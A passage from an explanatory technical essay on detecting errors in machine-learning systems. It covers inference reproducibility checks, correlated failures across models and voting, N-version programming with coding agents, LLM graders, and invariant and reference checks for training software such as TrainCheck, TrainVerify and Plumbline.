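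Karvonen and colleagues argue that such tests leave too much room for error, because many different answers can fit the same distribution. The ranking test could not reliably detect 8-bit weights, while Token-DiFR detected them with a few thousand tokens. They also showed that a provider can use cheaper 4-bit weights and still pass a check of average token probability by adjusting the temperature. A shared seed exposes this, because the individual tokens still differ.

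But the seed isn't always an advantage. The same average-probability check detected the small temperature change on mixed hardware that Token-DiFR missed. Token-DiFR also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it to check a closed model such as Claude, although Anthropic could use it on its own servers.

### Identical copies repeat the same mistakes

If the bank solves the rounding problem, so that its two machines always produce identical results when they work correctly, a mismatch reveals a hardware fault. But the second machine still repeats the monthly-income mistake and the model error, as the reference execution did. Adding a third machine and taking a vote wouldn't catch these errors either, because all three machines would refuse the loan.

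Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an inference engine that always returns zeros. It would be perfectly deterministic, because every run would produce the same output.

Requiring exact agreement makes shared bugs harder to detect. Detent's answers match only if the two runs use the same kernels and settings, so both runs also share any bugs in that software. For example, with the bug that Gu and colleagues describe, two vLLM servers would both have limited Gemma 3's attention to nearby tokens. The Transformers library gave the right result because its code was different. A checker that uses different software might avoid a shared bug, but it has to allow for larger rounding differences.

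A rerun can still expose an implementation fault that comes and goes, as Claude's compiler bug did. It would have been less useful against Anthropic's routing error, because sticky routing tended to send repeat requests to the same server. In both cases, engineers would also have had to tell a suspicious difference from normal variation between answers.

Most model errors don't appear and disappear as the server's load changes. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 school-level problems in the GSM8K mathematics test at temperature zero. They ran the test three times on an ordinary SGLang server, with 8 problems at once, then 64, then all of them. The wording of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions changed for 790 problems, but its final answer changed for only 33.

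Based on its reported accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B got about 83 problems wrong in the first run. Only 33 of its answers changed across the three runs, so it gave the same wrong answer every time to at least 50 of those problems. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives at least 54 of 70. A few of these may be mistakes in the test's answers, because both models scored two to three percentage points higher on a corrected version. Even so, a server that raised an alarm whenever reruns disagreed would have missed most of the wrong answers.

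### Sampling several answers

Rounding changes a model's answer only when two tokens have almost the same logit. A user can create much more variation by raising the temperature and asking the same question several times with different seeds. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the model is, rather than whether the computer worked correctly, and developers can use it to decide which answers a person should review.

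For a one-token answer, the software can read this uncertainty directly from the probabilities. For a longer answer, the model could reach the same conclusion through a huge number of texts, so sampling is a practical way to estimate how often it reaches that conclusion.

The software should compare the meaning of the answers, not their wording. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" should count as agreement, and so should most of the 790 reworded solutions. The software can group answers with the same meaning and calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings.

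Sampling works well when the model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Five independent samples would then disagree in about 91% of cases, which is a useful warning. A majority vote of the five would be wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer.

But suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. All five samples would then agree on that answer in 77% of cases, giving an entropy of 0, and the majority would be wrong in 99.9% of cases. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how strongly the model prefers an answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

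Whether sampling can reveal a model error therefore depends on how training produced it. A model that has seen little about a subject may guess differently each time, but one that learned a false claim from many documents is likely to repeat it. The first Epic Sepsis Model had no randomness, so scoring a missed patient again on the same data would have given the same low score. Training had made OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o more likely to flatter, so further samples would probably have contained more flattery.

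## Do different models fail independently enough for a vote to work?

Voting among identical copies of a model, or among repeated samples from it, can't correct a mistake that they all make. Engineers of aircraft and railway systems encountered this problem in ordinary software, because a bug makes every computer running the program fail on the same input. They call this a common-mode failure.

Their answer was N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's result. If one of the bank's three programmers had mistakenly used monthly income, the other two versions would have outvoted the mistake. To outvote a model error, the bank would need three different models. In both cases, voting helps less the more often the versions fail on the same inputs.

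### How shared failures change the arithmetic

Suppose three versions make a yes-or-no decision, and each is wrong with probability p. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong with the same probability as in triple execution, 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.1, this is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so the vote removes almost three quarters of the errors.

Now suppose that 60% of each version's failures are common to all three. On 6% of inputs, all three fail and the vote can't help. On the other 94%, each version must fail with probability q = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 0.043 to keep its overall failure rate at 0.1. If these remaining failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

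0.06 + 0.94 × (3q² − 2q³) ≈ 0.065

This rate is still lower than 0.1, but more than twice the rate for independent versions. Adding more versions hardly reduces it. With five versions, the rate would fall to 0.009 if all failures were independent, but only to 0.061 with the common failures.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

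Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent with exact numbers but sometimes gives a different result because of rounding. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, including programs from different universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes.

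Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures predict, not that it never works. They had also noted that their result came from a single, fairly small program.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

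Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on input x. For a randomly chosen input, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

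(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

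The difference can be much larger for software. In each row below, an average program fails on 10% of inputs:

| Which inputs cause failures | Share of programs that fail on them | Failure rate of a three-way vote |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally | 10% | 2.8% |
| 40% of inputs | 25% | 6.3% |
| 20% of inputs | 50% | 10.0% |
| 12.5% of inputs | 80% | 11.2% |

A vote helps on inputs that most programs handle correctly, but it makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong, because the majority outvotes the few correct programs.

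Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions an engineer might need. In one of their hypothetical examples, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and at most a tenth of programs fail on any one input. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen under their model.

Different development methods can help if they make different inputs hard to handle correctly. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to this case and shows that diverse methods make several versions less likely to fail together.

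### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming has been rare partly because hiring several teams is expensive. Coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code, make extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and three languages.

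Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 admission tests. In a million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed in 429 of the tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. One launch condition depends on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

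Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not much more than the average of 131 for groups of three. In 11,844 groups the majority never failed, while the other 5,452 groups averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. Voting therefore protected well against an unusually bad program, but did little against the common mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

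None of the 11 admitted programs written with Codex failed, so a user who had picked one of them would not have needed a vote. But the user could not have known this from the 200 admission tests, because all 48 programs passed them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, 65.9% of the program pairs for each problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. For tests with extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed numbers, the share was 71.8%.

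The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. A vote among three raised it to 0.90, and a vote among five to 0.91. Those gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the shares were 27% and 24%. Using different languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97 in a three-way vote, but one of them, GPT-OSS, had 0.98 on its own.

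Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are.

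These models are mostly small or fairly old, and the test left out problems that were very easy or very hard for them. The exact gains might differ for current agents, but Ron and colleagues found the same basic pattern with newer models.

### Models that make the decision themselves

Engineers can test a program written by a model against a specification before they use it, but when a model makes the decisions itself, each new input may need a judgement that nobody has tested. Separately developed models are also often trained on similar data. If the bank bought three loan models that different companies had trained on its old records, all three might learn that large debts lead to default and refuse the applicant with the student loan.

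Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

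Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The best models from different companies may therefore bring less diversity to a vote than they seem to.

When models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, they don't necessarily share a misconception. The question may have an especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be mistaken. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four tested models answered with D, although the official answer was B.

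Two models can give the same wrong answer because that option is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same wrong answer. It then scores how often pairs of models share wrong answers beyond that level, where 0 means no more than expected and 1 is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, models still shared more errors than expected.

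Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to estimate how many patterns two models' texts shared. Texts that share more patterns take up less space when compressed together. After a correction for character frequency, the pairs that shared the most patterns had an excess of 0.167 in shared errors, compared with 0.086 for the pairs that shared the fewest. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict shared errors in this way.

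This could help an operator choose models without needing labels, but the association was modest, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way improves the vote. Even the most different pairs of models shared more errors than expected.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally variable, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors.

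Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, although both might just be uncertain. The models are also old, so 0.77 is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

Shared errors can also affect people who deal with several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't rely on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

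### When a vote still helps

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides what looks like strong evidence against voting. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent after accounting for how hard each sentence pair was for people, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The vote was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

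Kohli summarises the overlap with the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models with ρ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. This means that the average error rate of the nine models is about as uncertain as that of two independent ones.

But comparing the vote with the best model is a demanding test, because Kohli identified that model from the same answers he used to score the vote. Qwen3-32B was best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and an operator without labels would not have known which to choose. On the first set, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the expected score of a model picked at random.

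Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If each model had failed independently in 8% of cases, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time (its error rate would be 3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.08). The correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, which corresponds to 1.41 effective votes.

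The same three models averaged 71% accuracy on a set of 300 safety-related comparisons, but their majority was right in only 68%. Adding more independent voters does not guarantee better decisions either, if those voters are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small, weaker open-weight models whose errors had little correlation with those of the leading ones. On the first set, this raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies did better, with 93.3%.

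In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Results were better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where agreement between different models could identify correct solutions better than reward models trained specifically to judge reasoning. In six of 198 problems, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong, but two of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole when the required answer was per gram.

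Operators also don't have to use a simple majority. If approving a bad loan costs a bank much more than refusing a good one, the bank might require all three models to approve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared such rules using 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks. Changing the number of votes needed for approval reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Most of this reduction came from accounting for the cost of each kind of mistake, since a rule that did so but assumed independent errors reduced losses by about 13%.

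The evidence supports using a vote to protect against choosing a poor model when the operator can't tell which one is best. It doesn't justify multiplying the models' error rates to estimate how often the vote will be wrong. If the operator has enough labelled examples to identify a clearly better model, using that model alone may work better.

### What disagreement and agreement tell an operator

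If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The operator can stop the decision without knowing which one. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used this principle to control its slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing. Two different programs ran on separate processors, and if their results differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. The bank could send applications to a loan officer when its models disagree.

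Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a decision is correct when the models share failures. In the earlier example, three models each fail on 10% of inputs, and 60% of those failures are common to all three. They would all agree on about 88.5% of decisions, and 6.8% of these unanimous decisions would be wrong, compared with 0.14% if their failures were independent. Sending every disagreement to a loan officer would catch 40% of any one model's mistakes, but the officer would have to review 11.5% of applications.

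Kohli's results show the same problem in practice. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors were independent. Every model was wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

*ClinEdge* (2026) gives medical examples of shared errors from a collection of difficult patient cases. In 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty about a case it got wrong. The cases are too few and too unusual to show how often systems make the same mistake, but in these cases a hospital that asked a second vendor's system would often have received the same wrong advice.

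A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answer and calculates how probable each token is. Low probabilities suggest the answer may be wrong. This method flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, retrieval and mathematics. Unlike repeated sampling, it can reveal a mistake that the first model makes every time. But if the second model has learned the same false claim, it may also give the wrong answer a high probability.

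### When one model grades another

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human labels are expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this practice by treating one model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

For example, suppose a grader is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 70 of those 90. Both are wrong on the other ten. If they give the same wrong answer to six of those ten, the grader marks the six as correct and gives the weaker model 76 instead of 70. A model that is better than the grader gets too low a score, because the grader marks its answer as wrong whenever the model is right and the grader is not.

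Using more graders can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues made ten graders out of five models by giving each model two different prompts. These graders produced 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. One set of answers looked significantly better than the other when every vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when each pair was counted only once. Across many different selections of 100 pairs, the two methods led to different conclusions in up to 28% of cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure the graders' accuracy and shared mistakes before relying on their votes for new answers.

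## Which invariants can be checked when the component is learned?

Voting compares a model's answer with answers from other models, which may contain the same mistake. An answer can also be checked against an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever a program runs correctly. Programmers often write invariants into their code as assertions, which stop the program or raise an alarm when a condition fails. The checksum rule behind ABFT is an invariant of matrix multiplication.

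Checking an invariant doesn't require a second copy of the program or a known right answer. But the check can only reveal errors that violate the invariant, so its value depends on how much of the correct behavior the invariant covers. Engineers can often write invariants that cover nearly all of the correct behavior of the software that trains and runs a model, but they can't do this for the model's decisions.

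### Inferring invariants from good runs

Programmers rarely write down every condition their code relies on. Daikon, a tool from the late 1990s, infers likely invariants by running a program on test cases, recording the values of its variables, and reporting properties that held throughout. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples such as a variable that is constant, is never zero, stays within a range, or is a linear function of another.

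Suppose that annual income in all of the bank's past applications was between 12 and 250 thousand. Daikon could report this range as a likely invariant of the loan software. The monthly-income mistake turns an income of 40 thousand into 3.33 thousand, which is outside the range. The check would catch the mistake for every applicant who earns less than 144 thousand a year. It would miss the mistake for an applicant who earns 180 thousand, because the resulting 15 thousand is within the range. It would also raise a false alarm for an applicant who really earns 300 thousand.

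An inferred rule describes only the runs it was inferred from, so its accuracy depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases, as Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) noted in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. In the 2001 journal version, the inference tool Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of small textbook programs. But according to *FlyCatcher* (2026), statistical tools of this kind are often inaccurate, and their rules often can't express what a complex system is supposed to do. FlyCatcher instead generates checks from tests that developers have already written.

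### Ten days of silent divergence in BLOOM-176B

The software that trains a model, unlike the model itself, is an ordinary program whose steps have definite correct results. For example, an optimiser step must change the weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical routines and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%.

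One of these errors occurred in 2022, while Hugging Face was training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights. The run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months, or about a million GPU-hours, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split the weights within most layers across several GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. The normalisation layers have few weights, so every GPU kept a full copy of them, and the copies were supposed to stay identical.

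Because of a bug, the optimiser clipped the gradient for the copied layers only on the first GPU. The copies therefore received different updates and drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. The developers found the problem while investigating another one, and spent nine more days merging the copies and limiting the damage.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the model's copies increased the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

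A simple invariant catches this bug: copies of a weight on different GPUs must be identical. The check can require exact equality, despite the rounding in training, because every GPU should apply the same update to the same numbers, so even a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one weight violates the invariant.

### How TrainCheck finds its rules

TrainCheck, a system by Jiang and colleagues, infers such rules from example programs that work. It starts with five templates, including one that requires two values to be equal, one that requires a function call to cause a particular change, and one that requires several calls to happen in a fixed order. It fills in the templates with variables and function calls from recorded runs, which produces many candidate rules.

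Most candidate invariants hold only in some situations. TrainCheck therefore collects the cases where a candidate held and those where it failed, and looks for a precondition that separates them. If it can't find one, it discards the candidate.

The candidate rule "the weights on two GPUs are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers were split across GPUs. A tool that keeps only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that whenever the rule held, the software had marked the weights' layer as not split, and the copies were on different GPUs in the group. The weights were also in GPU memory, but this was equally true when the rule failed, so TrainCheck dropped that condition.

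TrainCheck inferred the rule from a two-GPU run of an official example program that used a different optimiser. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each no more than one step after the error first took effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient length together found only two. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes such signals as coarse, noisy and only periodically sampled. TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop too early and one that corrupted a saved copy of the model, because it doesn't track the variables involved. It also helped to diagnose six other errors that users had reported but nobody had explained.

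False alarms were rare when the rules came from programs similar to the one under test. Jiang and colleagues tested 63 programs without known bugs, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 2% when they inferred the rules from five or six programs for similar tasks. Rules from a very different program can produce many more false alarms. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Of those 48, 26 were about a missing function that the model under test was never meant to use.

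TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2% when monitoring 100 rules. But it monitors only the parts of a program written in Python, so it can't check inside the low-level routines that do most of the arithmetic.

### When all the copies are wrong

Comparing copies can also reveal hardware faults. In 2023 the AI company Adept found that some of its machines occasionally miscalculated during training, although the memory's error counters showed nothing unusual. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how each machine regularly computed a checksum of its weights and compared it with the other machines' checksums.

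Whether comparing checksums reveals a fault depends on where the fault occurs. In Elsen and colleagues' setup, each machine computed a gradient from its own data, the machines added their gradients together, and each one used the total to update its copy of the weights. If a chip makes a mistake during the update, its copy differs from the rest and the checksums reveal it. If it makes a mistake while computing its own gradient, the wrong number goes into the total that every machine receives, so all the copies stay identical but wrong. Elsen and colleagues say that only repeating the computation can detect this.

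Elsen and colleagues also saw a case where a third of the machines had one checksum and two thirds had another. They concluded that one transfer had corrupted the finished total as the machines passed it around a ring, so every later machine received the wrong value. A majority vote would not have reliably identified the correct group, because a corruption early in the ring would affect most of the machines.

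The method also needs copies. Some training software saves memory by splitting all the weights across the machines, which leaves nothing to compare.

### Proving that a training plan matches the model

TrainCheck tests a program while it runs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead proves, before training starts, that the plan for splitting the work among GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the model's definition. The plan specifies which GPU does each calculation and when the GPUs exchange results.

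In the earlier matrix example, one entry was 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Suppose one GPU calculates the 6 and another the 16, and a communication step adds them. If a bug leaves out that step, the GPUs continue with 6 and 16 instead of 22. TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols, so the definition gives a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and the faulty plan gives only a₁b₁ on one GPU. A solver then determines whether the two expressions are equal for all possible values, which a test on a few inputs can't do.

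A large model has far too many numbers to treat this way directly, so TrainVerify divides the calculation into stages, proves each one separately and links the proofs. It also replaces the large matrices with small ones of the same structure. Lu and colleagues show that what is proved for the small matrices also holds for the large ones.

TrainVerify took eight hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours for a plan for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs. Lu and colleagues recreated 14 real bugs in plans for a smaller model, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute.

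The proof treats the symbols as exact numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding. It also doesn't cover memory-management mistakes in the software or faults in the libraries and chips that carry out the plan. It assumes the model's definition is correct, so a plan that reproduces a mistake in the definition passes.

### Comparing with an independent reference

Amazon uses a broader set of checks before long training runs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. It checks training text against the official chat template and tokenizer, and a reloaded run against its state when it was saved. Both must match exactly.

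Gradients can't match exactly, because the framework and the reference round differently. Plumbline therefore measures how much correct calculations differ. For each group of layers, it computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and ‖ ‖ means length. It measures one noise level by running the framework's standard setup twice, and another by running the reference in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger of the two. If the noise levels are 0.5% and 1%, for example, the gradient may differ from the reference by up to 4%.

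In runs without a known defect, the difference was at most 3.44 times the noise level. In steps where a known defect made the check fail, it was at least 4.35 times the noise level. A step fails only when the difference is more than 4 times the noise level, so the second figure had to be above 4, and it doesn't show how many defects cause smaller differences and pass.

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on five new models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed Plumbline's own tests for stable training. These are three of the silent problems:

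- **Missing stop signal.** The framework left the token that ends a reply out of the training targets for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model was not trained to stop.
- **Lost updates.** The optimiser changed weights directly in bfloat16, using very small steps. Of the sampled weights that should have changed, 92% kept their old values, just as 256 + 1 rounds to 256.
- **Swapped rows and columns.** When the software loaded gpt-oss-20b, it exchanged the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shape was still right and no shape check noticed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell normally.

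Wen and colleagues stress that the reference must be independent. When a framework first supports a new model, all its runs use the same new code, so comparing them with each other can miss a bug in that code. Plumbline can miss bugs for the same reason if the framework copies the reference implementation. One of the five models had no suitable reference, so its gradient check was inconclusive.

Plumbline can show that a team is training the released model correctly, but it can't detect bad advice that results from what the model learned, because the reference contains the same weights.

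### Rules for the decisions themselves

All of these rules concern how software computes a model. To write an equally complete rule for the loan decision, the bank would have to state which applicants will repay. It trained a model because nobody could write that rule. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) argue that proving a model correct requires a specification, which may be impossible to write when even people disagree about the right answer.

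People can still write down parts of the specification for a learned component. The weakest parts constrain only the size or form of an output. For example, engineers can record the range of each layer's activations during correct runs and treat a value outside that range as an error.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to GPU memory, which has only 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. The system gives each number a short label for the range it falls in, and uses the check bits to protect the labels rather than every bit of data. If an error moves a number into another range, the memory controller works out the original label and substitutes a typical value from that range. Errors that leave a number in its range go undetected. In simulations, most runs of an unprotected Llama 3.2-1B collapsed when one bit in a billion flipped, but with RangeGuard the model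 withstood a rate of one in a million.

Range checks suit hardware faults because the largest errors tend to do the most damage. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, a limit on output size caught far more of the harmful flips in exponent bits than in mantissa bits. But a wrong decision can also come from a number within the normal range. When the faulty chip halved a product in the toy loan model, the logit became −1.5, an ordinary score for a refusal.

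Format checks test whether an answer has the required form, such as valid code or either "approve" or "refuse". Anthropic's test for unexpected characters is one example. A slightly stronger check compares parts of an answer with each other. For example, a program that redid the sums would have flagged the faulty vLLM version's answer about the food order.

Kang and colleagues wrote rules like this, which they call model assertions, for models that recognise objects and heart rhythms. One raises an alarm if a car disappears from a video and reappears almost immediately. Another compares the objects found by a self-driving car's camera and its laser scanner. A third checks that a model's diagnosis doesn't switch back and forth in less than 30 seconds, because under a medical guideline atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, has to last at least that long to count.

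Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues examined 50 random alarms from each and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors. The model had been more confident in some of these errors than in 94% of its detections, so a monitor that checked only for low confidence would have missed them. They also used the alarms to improve the video model, filling in missing cars from neighbouring frames and retraining it on the corrected frames, which raised its accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

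These figures don't show how many errors the assertions failed to catch. The check for flickering won't catch a car that the model misses in every frame, and the check that the camera and laser scanner agree won't catch a car that both miss.

### Comparing answers to related inputs

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. In the loan model, for example, the score must not fall when income rises and nothing else changes.

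This check would expose a model that had learned a negative weight for income. It doesn't expose the model error in the earlier example, where training had set the debt weight to −0.3 instead of −0.2. That model's score still rises with income and falls with debt. It treats every applicant by the same sensible-looking rule, and still refuses one who would repay. The table shows what four checks would do with the three versions of that refusal:

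| Check | Hardware fault (logit −1.5) | Monthly instead of annual income (logit −3.2) | Model error (logit −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is between 12 and 250 thousand | Passes | Alarm | Passes |
| Logit is between −10 and 25 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Answer is "approve" or "refuse" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Score does not fall when income rises | Alarm only if the fault affects the second run but not the first | Passes | Passes |

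A consistently wrong model can pass all of these checks. The first Epic Sepsis Model was also a fixed weighted sum, so its scores could have stayed in the normal range and risen with every warning sign while the model still missed most patients with sepsis.

Relations for language models are less exact than those for loan scores. A typical one is that rewording a question should not change the answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are now old models.

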